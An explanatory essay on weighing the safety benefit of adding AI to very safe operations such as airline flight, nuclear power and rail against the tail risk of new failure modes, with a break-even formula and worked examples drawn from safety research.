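# The benefit and the tail risk of adding AI to highly reliable systems

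## How some operations became highly reliable, and why further gains are hard

Highly reliable operations are activities that could kill many people at once but very rarely do, such as scheduled airline flight, air traffic control, nuclear power and passenger rail. Their operators can now add artificial intelligence (AI) to nearly any part of the work, as software that warns, recommends, steers or checks. A tool that prevents a third of accidents is worth having where accidents are common, even if it causes a few of its own. But if accidents happen only once in ten million runs, the tool can prevent little harm, and one new fault that causes accidents at the same rate is enough to cancel the benefit. When is adding AI justified, and what would someone need to know to decide?

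A hypothetical operation has 10 million runs a year and 100 deaths per serious accident. Its baseline accident rate, the rate without the AI, is one serious accident per 10 million runs, so 100 people die in an average year. The headroom is the number of those yearly deaths that the proposed AI could prevent. In practice it is well below 100, because no tool addresses every cause. A new failure mode is a way of failing that did not exist before the AI was added. The break-even rate is the rate of new accidents at which the harm they add equals the harm the AI prevents.

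### Counting rare failures

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by some measure of exposure, and the choice of measure matters a good deal. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, gives a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. That is roughly one in 9 million, close to the rate for the invented operation. A person who took one flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

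Nuclear power has no separate runs to count, so analysts count reactor-years. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) cites estimates ranging from one serious meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600. At 8,760 hours a year, that is one per 11 to 32 million hours of operation. About 400 reactors were running worldwide shortly before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. At the estimated rates, that many reactors would have a serious meltdown every three to nine years on average.

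Driving offers an everyday comparison. Deaths on British roads fell from about 100 per billion vehicle-kilometres in 1950 to around five, according to The Conversation's *Planes, trains and automobiles*. The table converts all three figures for a two-hour flight and a 20-kilometre drive at 50 kilometres an hour.

| Operation | Harm counted | Per run | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flight | Death of a given passenger | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 18 million |
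| Nuclear reactor | Serious meltdown | no natural run | 1 in 11 to 32 million |
| Car journey | Death on the road | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 4 million |

A short drive and a flight look about equally dangerous per trip, but the drive is four or five times as dangerous per hour and, if the flight covers 1,500 kilometres, about seventy times as dangerous per kilometre. All three comparisons are valid, but Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, observe that an industry's choice of unit often reflects how comfortable it is with its risk. Anyone selling a tool may also be tempted to choose a unit that makes the risk look small. Suppose a vendor offers an AI that errs once in a billion decisions. If it makes a thousand decisions per run, it errs once in a million runs. If every error caused an accident, that would be ten times the baseline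 rate of the invented operation.

Aircraft designers measure reliability per flight-hour. In the 1970s, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the world's aircraft had roughly four accidents per million hours. Regulators attributed a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours, to aircraft systems, and set an objective of fewer than one per 10 million. An aircraft has many systems whose failure could bring it down, so each is allowed only a small fraction of that rate. Downer reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants an average of more than a billion flight-hours between failures of any one safety-critical system.

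An accident rate also doesn't measure how severe each accident is. In *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, Elvik and Voll (2014) reconstructed the record of fatal train accidents in Norway from 1962 to 2011, counting collisions, derailments and trains that struck fixed objects. They found 23 accidents and 81 deaths, with 46 of the deaths in just two accidents, in 1975 and 2000. This is an example of tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from very rare and very severe events. Tail risk makes even the current level of danger hard to estimate. Elvik and Voll's fitted trend gives 0.17 fatal train accidents a year for 2011, but the expected number of deaths that year ranges from 0.33 to 1.01, depending on which average number of deaths per accident is used. Ten years of data would not resolve the uncertainty, because whether a given decade includes a major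 accident is largely luck.

### Reliability is a different property from safety

People in these industries often use "reliability" and "safety" interchangeably, but an AI's test results usually concern only reliability. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that turns out its product year after year while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe.

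Their best example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut the engines down. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked an interaction between them. Testing each component against its specifications would not have exposed the problem.

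A decision that is correct locally can also create danger elsewhere. A pilot who breaks off a landing because the runway looks unsafe is right to do so, yet Leveson and colleagues report near misses in which the climbing aircraft came too close to another taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot lacked information about the wider situation. An AI that recommends excellent decisions for one aircraft, ward or control room has the same limitation unless somebody has worked out how its recommendations affect operations elsewhere.

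### What an AI addition can be

The least intrusive form of automation is an alarm, which monitors the operation and calls attention to possible problems. Cockpits have had non-AI alarms for nearby traffic and rising ground for decades. An advisory tool recommends what to do but leaves the action to a person. An automatic controller acts by itself. Norway's conventional automatic train control, for example, calculates the speed of a train approaching a red signal and applies the brakes if the driver has not slowed enough.

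An AI may also replace a check that a human used to make. Norwegian railways provide an example of removing such a check, though without AI. On passenger trains, the conductor makes a second check of the departure signal before the train leaves. Freight trains carry only a driver, and many years ago the railway simplified their departure routine to remove the second check. Elvik and Voll interpret this partly as a way to save money and partly as an adjustment to later safeguards that would catch a mistake.

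Back-office tools sort incident reports, plan maintenance or draft procedures, and never touch a run directly. Norwegian rail staff filed 15,995 incident reports in 2011, up from 2,722 in 2002, and sorting that many is an obvious use for a language model. Errors in such work reach the operation late, through people who may not know where the errors came from.

Adding an AI as an alarm or an adviser leaves the old operation in place, at least at first, whereas replacing a check with an AI removes something that contributed to the baseline rate. The risk can therefore differ greatly between the two cases even when the software is identical.

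### Amalberti's plateau

René Amalberti, a French physician and psychologist who had led human-factors work for Europe's joint aviation regulators, published *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* in 2001. He placed the best systems near one disaster in 10 million events and argued that systems that reach this level stop improving. A reliability plateau is a level at which a mature system's accident rate stops falling, or falls only slowly, whatever anyone adds. Amalberti's explanation begins with the claim that each kind of safety measure works over a limited range. Past that range, an organisation has to keep the measure because dropping it would bring the old accidents back, but doing more of it does not make the system safer.

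The 2005 paper on health care spells out the ranges. At the dangerous end are people who push their own limits with nobody to stop them. Climbers who go for more than three of the 8,000-metre Himalayan peaks run a risk of death above 1 in 30, a figure that had held for over fifty years. These climbers are experts, so more skill is no remedy; what helps is a limit on what anyone may attempt. The next gains come from reducing individual autonomy and making people work as teams. After that, professionals have to become interchangeable. Airline passengers neither know nor care who is flying, and patients mostly feel the same about anaesthetists, whose healthy patients face a risk of death from the anaesthetic close to one in a million. Patients choose their surgeon by name, and surgery runs nearer to one in 10,000. (Surgery is surely more dangerous than anaesthesia whoever performs it, so the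 comparison proves less than Amalberti and colleagues want from it.)

Close to the limit, only two recommendations remain, which are simplification and arbitration from the top to stop one department from protecting itself by shifting risk to another. Amalberti and colleagues think that further rules can do harm at this stage. In their account, accidents have become so rare that reports of small events are no longer much help in predicting the next large one. Managers and regulators still feel pressure to act, especially because the public is less forgiving of a very safe industry. So they add rules without evidence that they work, and nobody dares to remove old ones because evidence is lacking there too. European aviation regulators were producing more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year while the accident rate stayed flat. Some contradicted others, and pilots broke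 more of them.

Rules that prevent some accidents can also contribute to others. At the Alnabru freight yard in Oslo, staff did not know of a rule that they should set the parking brake on any train left for more than four hours, and in 2010 a set of empty wagons rolled away towards the harbour. But in 1993 a Norwegian driver set off with the parking brake on, stopped when smoke appeared, and got out to release it. The locomotive then rolled backwards into a local train, and several people died. People also don't always follow rules. *Compliance and initiative* (Costa, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes a Brazilian unit that makes radioactive drugs, where a second person was supposed to check the assembly of each production kit. The workers had proposed this check themselves but did not carry it out, because the second person was busy at that moment and saw little use in it, and the first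 operator had developed his own careful checking routine.

Blood transfusion is the clearest case of a safety measure that reduced one harm but increased another. Donor restrictions cut the transmission of HIV and hepatitis tenfold over two decades. They also reduced the blood supply and made doctors reluctant to give transfusions, and severe anaemia, which had almost disappeared in France, came back.

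A similar argument applies to automation. Modern airliners have protections that override a pilot who makes excessive control inputs or flies too fast or too slow. Amalberti and colleagues count these protections among the important causes of several accidents and near misses of the time, because crews misunderstood the software's logic. A Norwegian train driver told interviewers that drivers sometimes let the automatic brake stop the train. In *Navigating Safety*, Amalberti (2013) describes a general trade-off in which rules and standardisation make an organisation safer but leave its operators less able to cope with surprises.

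The examples are real, and the account of rules being added but never removed will be familiar to anyone who has worked in a regulated industry. The argument is weakest on the net effect, because nobody in this literature has measured whether the two-hundredth rule or the latest cockpit protection raised the accident rate overall. The accidents a protection caused have to be weighed against those it prevented, which leave no record. The stated limit has also changed. It was one in 10 million in 2001, one in a million for commercial aviation in 2005, and one in a million again in Amalberti's lecture *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, where the scale ends with the words "No system beyond this point".

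### Did flying reach a plateau?

Aviation is the main example of the supposed plateau, so its later record is a fair test. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) tracks the chance that a passenger who boards a flight dies on it. Worldwide, it was one in 350,000 in 1968–1977, one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Between the last two periods the risk fell below one in 10 million, declining by about 7 percent a year, which is no slower than the long-run pace. By comparison, ETSC's *Transport Safety Performance in the EU* reports that road deaths in the European Union, relative to the amount of traffic, fell by an average of 5.3 percent a year up to the turn of the century, and nobody thinks roads were near a limit then.

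A single year's results are weak evidence of whether safety is improving. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, put the fatality risk at 0.11 per million flights in 2022, 0.03 in 2023 and 0.06 in 2024. In June 2025 the crash of Air India Flight 171 killed 241 people on board, about as many as the association had counted for the whole of 2024. In the invented operation, which averages one accident a year, 37 percent of years will have none and 8 percent will have three or more. Over ten years it would average ten accidents if the rate stayed constant and between seven and eight if the rate fell 7 percent a year, but chance alone moves a count of ten by about three. Someone who runs a single airline or a single country's reactors could therefore go a decade without knowing whether the accident rate had reached a plateau.

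Norwegian rail shows a similar pattern. Elvik and Voll studied it with Amalberti's paradoxes in mind, and their fitted trend shows accidents per train-kilometre falling by more than 80 percent over the fifty years. The rate rose in 2010 and 2011, but it had been unusually low just before, so it may only have been returning to normal. They conclude that it is not always possible to tell whether a very safe system is still improving. World averages are also hard to interpret because they mix countries with very different records. Part of the improvement in flying may come from weaker carriers catching up while the best ones do not improve.

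So the strict version of the plateau, a limit at one in 10 million, looks wrong for aviation. A weaker version still holds, and it is most of what matters for a decision about AI. Risk can keep falling by similar percentages, while each reduction saves fewer lives per flight. Halving a risk of one death in 350,000 boardings saves about 1,400 lives per billion boardings. Going from one in 7.9 million to one in 13.7 million, nearly another halving, saves about 54. But the harm from a new failure mode does not shrink with the baseline risk. A fault that kills in one run out of 10 million is as deadly in a very safe operation as in a poor one, though nobody would notice it in the poor one.

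### Downer's answer: stable designs and learning from service

Understanding what made flying so reliable would help us judge whether adding AI would preserve it. Downer finds it puzzling that jetliners are more reliable than anyone should be able to make them. To show by test that a system runs a billion hours between failures, engineers would have to run one specimen without fault for over 114,000 years, and testing many at once would still be impractical. They therefore combine shorter tests with calculations about backup systems, and both rely on assumptions about how closely a test resembles real use.

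Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains why each further gain in reliability is harder. For a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must foresee whatever might happen in 10,000 hours. For one that fails once in 100,000, they must also foresee events that are ten times rarer, such as an odd combination of inputs or a material that corrodes in an unusual climate. Each nine added to "99.99 percent" makes it more likely that something nobody thought to test will determine the outcome. In his book *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer uses the title phrase for the resulting failures, in which competent people held reasonable beliefs that were false.

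Yet decades of service data show that most airliners are about as reliable as calculated. Downer's explanation is that the FAA bases its predictions on the performance of earlier aircraft rather than on the calculations. It judges that the changes will not make matters worse and assumes that the new type will do about as well as the old. This works because new airliners differ little from earlier ones. Manufacturers have refined one basic design for almost seventy years. Fly-by-wire controls (electronic signals in place of cables) and composite materials were both expected to save a lot of weight and fuel, but manufacturers still waited until military aircraft had used them for decades.

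Predicting a system's reliability takes only a stable design and a good record, but improving it also requires investigating failures. When two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators traced the losses to stress fractures that had started at the corners of the square windows and that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Most lessons are narrower, such as how metal fatigues around a particular pattern of rivets in humid, salty air, and they stop being useful when someone changes the rivets. Keeping a design stable lets such lessons accumulate, because the old ones still apply.

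Downer's test case is Concorde, a supersonic airliner that needed a new wing shape, new alloys, an unusual landing gear and a higher cruising altitude. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. Downer puts its safety record an order of magnitude behind that of ordinary jets, but one crash is too little evidence for that conclusion. One crash in 50,000 flights is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million, a range that includes the one-in-a-million figure for commercial aviation at the time. The record does show that 24 years without a fatal accident had established very little about Concorde's safety.

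Reactors are permanently in a similar position. There are only a few hundred, of several basic types and generations, and builders adapt each to its site. After Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, nuclear experts said that the designs of the failed reactors had little bearing on plants elsewhere. Downer replies that, if so, years of safe operation at other plants also have little bearing on how reliable a given plant is.

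An obvious difficulty with design stability is that nobody can say in advance how much change is too much. Historians of Boeing's 787 found that many engineers considered the move to composites radical, but Downer thinks this only shows how conservative the engineers are. He accepts that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but that they can never define a light modification exactly. People might call a change small just because it turned out well. Even so, the argument explains much about aviation safety that test-based accounts do not, and it has several implications for any large change, including adding an AI.

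The invented operation's one-in-10-million figure was measured over years in which certain people, equipment and procedures worked together. Once an AI takes over one of the checks, the figure is only a forecast for the new arrangement. The change may also remove protections learned from past accidents. If a procedure was introduced after an accident thirty years ago and depends on a controller noticing something while writing it down, a tool that does the writing removes that protection, and possibly nobody remembers why it was there.

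Experience can come from elsewhere, as it did for fly-by-wire, if the other setting is similar enough and can better tolerate failures. The experience also has to be with the same system. A supplier that replaces its model every few months leaves its customers with several short records instead of one long one. The effects of a change also become clear far faster in an operation with 10 million runs a year than in one with a few hundred plants that all differ from one another.

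### Are the last accidents avoidable?

An older dispute in sociology bears on how reliable these operations can become. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued that technologies with two properties will have accidents however well people run them. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot follow. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. In such systems, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, and Perrow called these accidents "normal". Adding safeguards may only make the system more complex.

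Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others replied by studying organisations that would be expected to have such accidents but did not, including US air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. People in them worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations and let whoever knows most make the decisions. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

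Leveson and colleagues think both camps are wrong, and for related reasons. Perrow sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling, but these are features of particular designs. He ranked aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems, yet they have very good safety records, while mining and much of manufacturing, which he ranked as safer, have bad ones. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the properties from a rough idea of the accident rates. In his defence, he meant accidents that arise from unforeseen interactions, so deaths in mines do not count against him, and the clean record for nuclear weapons hides some alarming near misses. But defending the theory this way makes it hard to test.

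The high-reliability researchers picked organisations that already had good records, so their studies cannot show that the habits they saw there caused the records. The settings were also unusually favourable to safety. A sailor who aborts a landing can only move things towards a safe state, and in peacetime a carrier can wait for better weather. La Porte himself said that the people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work and that their technical processes hardly changed. Few companies could copy those conditions. The dispute continues in *Safety III* (2026), which presents high-reliability theory as the opposite of the engineering approach to safety.

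Anyone who adds an AI to a highly reliable operation gives up some of that stability and some of that knowledge, at least for a time. But leaving an operation unchanged can also cause problems. Leveson and colleagues note that US air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years because attempts to introduce new technology safely had failed, and they blame this for the threat of gridlock in the skies. They say the system was so safe because its designers had divided the airspace into sectors with few links between them, and had kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller could correct a mistake before it mattered. An AI that predicted conflicts well enough to let aircraft fly closer together would use up that margin, even if all its predictions were right.

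## Comparing the harm removed with the harm added

Adding an AI to an existing operation can change the expected number of deaths by preventing some accidents, causing others, and altering how well people handle everything else. The prevented accidents are the easiest to estimate because the operation has records of similar ones. Counting only those accidents will always make the AI look beneficial.

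### The formula and the break-even rate

Take a single run. Let p be the baseline accident rate, S the average number of deaths in an accident, and r the share of accidents that the AI prevents. The AI then removes r × p × S expected deaths. Let q be the rate of new accidents and D the number of deaths in each, so that they add q × D. A share 1 − r of the old accidents remains, and h is the proportion by which these rise or fall because people perform differently. Altogether:

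> change in expected deaths per run = qD + h(1 − r)pS − rpS

The AI saves lives if the total is negative. Setting the total to zero and solving for q gives the break-even rate:

> break-even rate = (pS ÷ D) × [r − h(1 − r)]

If the new accidents are no worse than the old ones and people perform as before, this reduces to r × p, an allowance under which the AI can cause accidents at most as often as it prevents them. A tenfold improvement in the baseline makes this allowance ten times smaller, so a tool that was worth adding twenty years ago may not be worth adding now, even if the tool is the same.

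### Fifteen lives a year

The hypothetical operation has 10 million runs, one accident and 100 deaths in an average year. Suppose that a proposed AI addresses 30 percent of accident causes and prevents half of the accidents they lead to. Then r is 0.15, and the AI saves 15 lives a year. New accidents of equal severity would cancel this benefit if they occurred 1.5 times per 100 million runs, or about once every seven years. If each new accident killed 1,000 people, the break-even rate would be 1.5 per billion runs, or about one every 67 years. An AI that caused these larger accidents at five times the break-even rate would still have almost an even chance of causing none in its first ten years.

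The AI can also do net harm without causing any accidents of its own, if the accidents it doesn't prevent become more frequent. Those accidents still kill 85 people a year, so an increase of about 18 percent (15 ÷ 85) would cancel out the 15 deaths the AI prevents. An increase of 10 percent would add 8.5 deaths a year and lower the break-even rate for new accidents to 0.65 per 100 million runs.

The 30 percent estimate is itself uncertain. An operation with one accident a year has about ten to study after a decade, so 30 percent means three accidents, and reclassifying one of them changes the estimated saving by five lives a year. Most accidents also have several causes, and an analyst who credits the AI with preventing every accident in which a cause it addresses played a part will overstate r. If Downer is right about how the aviation industry learns from accidents, the operator has already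 fixed much of what caused the accidents on record, so future accidents will have different causes and the AI may be less effective at preventing them.

### The same AI where accidents are common

The same AI could instead be added to an operation that has one accident per 10,000 runs, with everything else unchanged. If each accident killed 100 people, there would be 100,000 deaths a year, which nobody would tolerate. In real activities near this rate, such as surgery, accidents kill one person at a time, but the break-even rate is the same as long as the accidents the AI causes are as severe as those it prevents.

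| | One accident per 10 million runs | One accident per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year without the AI | 100 | 100,000 |
| Deaths the AI prevents | 15 | 15,000 |
| Break-even rate, new accidents kill 100 | 1.5 per 100 million runs | 1.5 per 100,000 runs |
| Break-even rate, new accidents kill 1,000 | 1.5 per billion runs | 1.5 per million runs |
| Rise in remaining accidents that cancels the gain | 18% | 18% |
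| Net effect if the AI also causes one 100-death accident a year | 85 more deaths | 14,900 fewer deaths |

A fault that causes one extra accident a year makes the AI clearly harmful in the safe operation, but cancels less than 1 percent of its benefit in the dangerous one. The 18 percent is the same in both columns because the benefit and the remaining accidents both scale with the baseline accident rate. A high accident rate therefore reduces the harm from new failure modes relative to the benefit, but not the harm from staff becoming less careful.

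Doctors have measured the same pattern in patients. Class 1 antiarrhythmic drugs steady the heartbeat, and many randomised trials tested whether they prevent death after a heart attack. Boissel, Kahoul and colleagues (2013), in *Effect Model Law*, describe a 1993 analysis that plotted each trial's one-year death rate with the drug against the rate without it. The fitted line was:

> death rate with the drug = 0.56 × death rate without it + 5.3 percentage points

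The drugs prevented 44 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, but they also killed about five in every 100 patients, regardless of how ill the patients were. They therefore reduced a 20 percent risk of death to 16.5 percent but raised a 5 percent risk to 8.1 percent. The two effects cancel at a risk of about 12 percent without the drugs, and below that the drugs killed more patients than they saved.

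The threshold is uncertain, because moving either the slope (±0.18) or the constant (±2.6 points) to the edge of its margin puts the threshold anywhere from 6 to 20 percent. Boissel and colleagues also warn that fitting a line to trial averages can give a misleading slope. But the general point doesn't depend on these figures. In *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) started from standard dose-response equations and again found that a treatment with separate mechanisms for benefit and harm hurts the patients at lowest risk.

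The drug analogy may overstate the harm AI would add to a very safe operation. A drug's toxicity may be much the same in every patient, but a very safe operation has more people and equipment that could catch an AI's mistake than a careless one does, so the same software might cause fewer accidents there. It would have to cause a thousand times fewer to offset the difference between the two columns of the table.

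### When people work differently, and when one stage is weak

The change in human performance, h, can be positive or negative. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models workers who choose how much effort to make alongside an unreliable AI, and shows that a more proficient AI can lower output if the workers cut back by more than the AI contributes. Output may fall if the returns to extra input diminish at an accelerating rate, but a more proficient AI raises output if the diminishing slows as input grows. Because this is a theorem about stylised workers, it shows that such a loss is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

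In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb describe an effect that could make h negative, meaning that fewer of the remaining accidents would happen. Their worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. For example, a controller who no longer types up handover notes can watch the traffic for longer.

Gans and Goldfarb build on a model of production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production takes n tasks. The quality Q of each task is the share of the product's maximum value that survives it on average, so 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product completely. Expected output is:

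> k^a × n × B × (Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₙ)

Here k is capital, a measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital when nothing goes wrong. Because the qualities multiply, the gain from improving one task is proportional to the product of the other tasks' qualities. Suppose nine of ten tasks have a quality of 0.99. If the quality of the tenth drops from 0.99 to 0.89, output falls by about 9 percent of the maximum. If the other nine are at 0.7, the same drop reduces output by only 0.4 percent of the maximum, because most of the output is already lost. This is why, in Kremer's model, firms with excellent staff in nine jobs will pay the most for an excellent tenth worker.

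Whether an AI raises or lowers the accident rate depends on the reliability of the stage it replaces. By Kremer's measure, an operation that fails once in 10,000 runs and one that fails once in 10 million are both nearly perfect, so a given AI error destroys almost the same amount in each. Their accident rates can still move in opposite directions. Suppose each operation has ten equally reliable stages, and a failure in any one causes an accident. In the safer operation, each stage fails once in 100 million runs, so replacing one with an AI that fails once in a million raises the accident rate elevenfold. In the other operation, each stage fails once in 100,000 runs, so the same replacement cuts accidents by 9 percent.

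Kremer assumes that mistakes at different tasks are independent and that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. But safety engineers spend much of their time using quantity to make up for quality, by adding a second pump, pilot or signature. If an independent check stops 99 of every 100 AI errors, the AI in the safe operation causes one accident per 100 million runs, no more than the stage it replaced. Kremer's calculation is right for an AI that takes over a stage with no check on its errors.

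He also considers production in sequence, where workers can spot a spoiled item and stop working on it. The best workers then belong at the end, because a mistake there destroys the most work. For example, Rembrandt painted the face and hands himself after his assistants had prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure. Safety is another reason to be strict about late stages, because few people are left to notice a mistake.

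### How many AI errors become accidents

The formula's new-accident rate q combines how often the AI errs with how often an error gets past everyone. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the two:

> expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average severity when harm occurs. A ranges from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores, which measure how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is to override and how long people take to detect a failure. Good override controls therefore don't lower A if nobody would notice the failure in time.

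The middle term, P(H | F, A), is the most useful. If faulty outputs do harm whenever someone carries them out, and only then, this term is the chance that a faulty output gets carried out. An operator can measure it by logging the errors that staff stop. Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. Failures occur in 3 percent of them, and each failure that takes effect loses the lender $50,000. If 85 percent take effect, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers stop 85 percent of failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000 a month, and the review costs $100,000, far less than the loss it prevents.

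The same step converts the break-even rate of the invented operation into a limit on the AI's dangerous errors. If reviewers stop 85 percent of errors, the AI could make at most one dangerous error per 10 million runs, or one per 10 billion decisions if it makes a thousand decisions per run. If reviewers stop 99 percent, the limit rises to 1.5 dangerous errors per million runs. Both limits are still demanding, so the quality of the review deserves as much attention as the quality of the model.

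The decomposition covers the harm that the AI adds but leaves out the accidents it prevents. Under it, more automation can only raise the expected loss, and the benefits appear elsewhere in the paper, as lower operating costs. The decomposition also assumes that harm requires a failure, but the Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs, software and engines all worked to specification. Nor does it include accidents that a reviewer causes by overruling a correct recommendation.

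Another assumption is that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah themselves doubt this, suggesting that a high level of automation may have discouraged thorough testing at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. In August 2012, Knight deployed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

The paper's numerical treatment of the Knight case is weak. It sets $440 million equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where P(F) is the chance of failure and $500 million is the paper's estimate of the most that Knight could have lost, and concludes that the chance of failure was 98 percent. But the formula gives an expected loss, which is an average that includes the days when nothing went wrong, while $440 million is what Knight lost on one day. The chance of a disaster can't be calculated from the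 loss in a single one. The scenarios that follow also don't clearly support the paper's emphasis on oversight. Better oversight cuts the hypothetical loss by 83 percent and better testing cuts it by 90 percent, but the paper doesn't compare what each would cost.

### Why severity matters as much as frequency

Knight lost almost $10 million a minute. If someone had stopped the software after five minutes, the loss would have been closer to $50 million, assuming it built up evenly. Stopping it would have reduced the severity of the harm without changing the probability of failure or the probability that the failure did harm. Srivastava and Sah leave open how severity varies with automation, which may be the most important gap in their account for safety.

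Engineers often treat severity as fixed. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that risk is usually the product of severity and frequency, so if severity is fixed, engineers can limit risk by limiting how often failures happen. They also point out that AI can introduce entirely new hazards when it takes over work that used to need human perception or judgment. There is no reason to expect a new hazard to be as severe as the old ones, so it is a guess to assume that D equals S because past accidents killed 100 people.

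D could be larger partly because a single model may run at many sites and every copy has the same faults, whereas one human controller's bad day does not spread to controllers elsewhere. In December 2025 a US regulator disclosed a recall by the robotaxi company Waymo over a software issue that could make its vehicles pass stopped school buses. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites the recall in arguing that average performance is a poor guide in high-stakes work, because rare conditions can account for most of the harm.

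The invented operation has about 1,140 runs an hour. Suppose that a faulty update reaches every site at once and makes one run in 100 end in an accident, and that staff need an hour to withdraw it. The update would cause 11 accidents and roughly 1,100 deaths, cancelling more than 70 years of the AI's benefit. Until then, the record would have shown only lives saved. If the operator had updated one site in twenty first and waited a day before updating the rest, the same fault would, with luck, have caused at most one accident.

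Averages from past accidents are also unreliable when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Nuclear accident costs are an extreme case. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) puts the damage from Fukushima, the largest event in its data, at $166 billion. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) describes such damage with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^−α, and gives α as 0.4. At that value, losses above $10 billion are 40 percent as common as losses above $1 billion, so each tenfold step up in size contributes about four times as much to the expected damage as the step below it.

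A Pareto distribution has an infinite average when α is 1 or less. Real damage has a limit, so the true average is finite, but it depends almost entirely on where that limit lies, and past accidents provide very little information about it. The outlier study classes the largest nuclear accidents as "dragon kings", events too big even for the heavy-tailed pattern, which arise when a radiation release passes some threshold and grows out of control, though there are few such accidents to test this on. An analyst who used the average cost of the accidents before Fukushima would have been badly wrong under either explanation.

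A milder example shows how this affects the break-even rate. Suppose that 90 percent of an AI's new accidents would kill 10 people, 9 percent would kill 100 and 1 percent would kill 10,000. The average is 118 deaths. Someone who studies 20 of these accidents has an 82 percent chance of seeing none that kill 10,000, and would then typically estimate the average at about 18 deaths. They would estimate the break-even rate at 8 per 100 million runs, when the true rate is 1.3 per 100 million.

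How much this matters depends on what caps the loss. A single airliner crash can kill the people aboard and some on the ground, which is a fairly firm cap. A reactor, a power grid or a program that steers a whole fleet has no cap that low. Anyone estimating D should be able to say what would stop the harm from growing and how quickly. This comparison counts 1,000 deaths in one disaster the same as 1,000 separate deaths, but some decision rules give the disaster extra weight, which would tighten the limits further.

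### Adding time, fuel and staff

Few operators buy an AI only to prevent accidents. They also want shorter flights, lower fuel bills or fewer people on shift, and comparing these benefits with deaths requires a common unit. The FAA's *Economic Values For Investment and Regulatory Decisions, A Guide* gives dollar values for passengers' time, aircraft costs, labour and avoided deaths.

US agencies convert expected deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of a person willing to pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying in a given year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million. The figure is a price for small reductions in risk, not the worth of a particular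 person. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), since updated, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

At that value, the 15 lives that the AI saves are worth $213 million a year. Airlines for America's *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025), from the US airlines' trade body, reports that a minute of taxiing or flying cost $100.76 in 2024, including $35.23 for crew and $33.06 for fuel. If the AI shortens each of 10 million flights by one minute, the airlines save about $1 billion. Saving 13 seconds per flight would be worth as much as saving the 15 lives. The true saving from a one-minute reduction is probably smaller, because landing early doesn't reduce what an airline pays for its aircraft and may not reduce what it pays its crews, but the fuel alone would be worth $331 million.

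Including the $1 billion raises the break-even rate from 1.5 to 8.6 new accidents per 100 million runs. At that rate the AI would prevent 15 deaths a year and cause 86, yet the calculated benefits would still equal the harms. Many people would find that unacceptable, and they have some grounds, because the value of a statistical life comes mainly from studies of the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Those workers were paid for the risk, whereas passengers who face a higher risk so that an airline can save fuel may get nothing unless fares fall, and they are unlikely to know about the trade.

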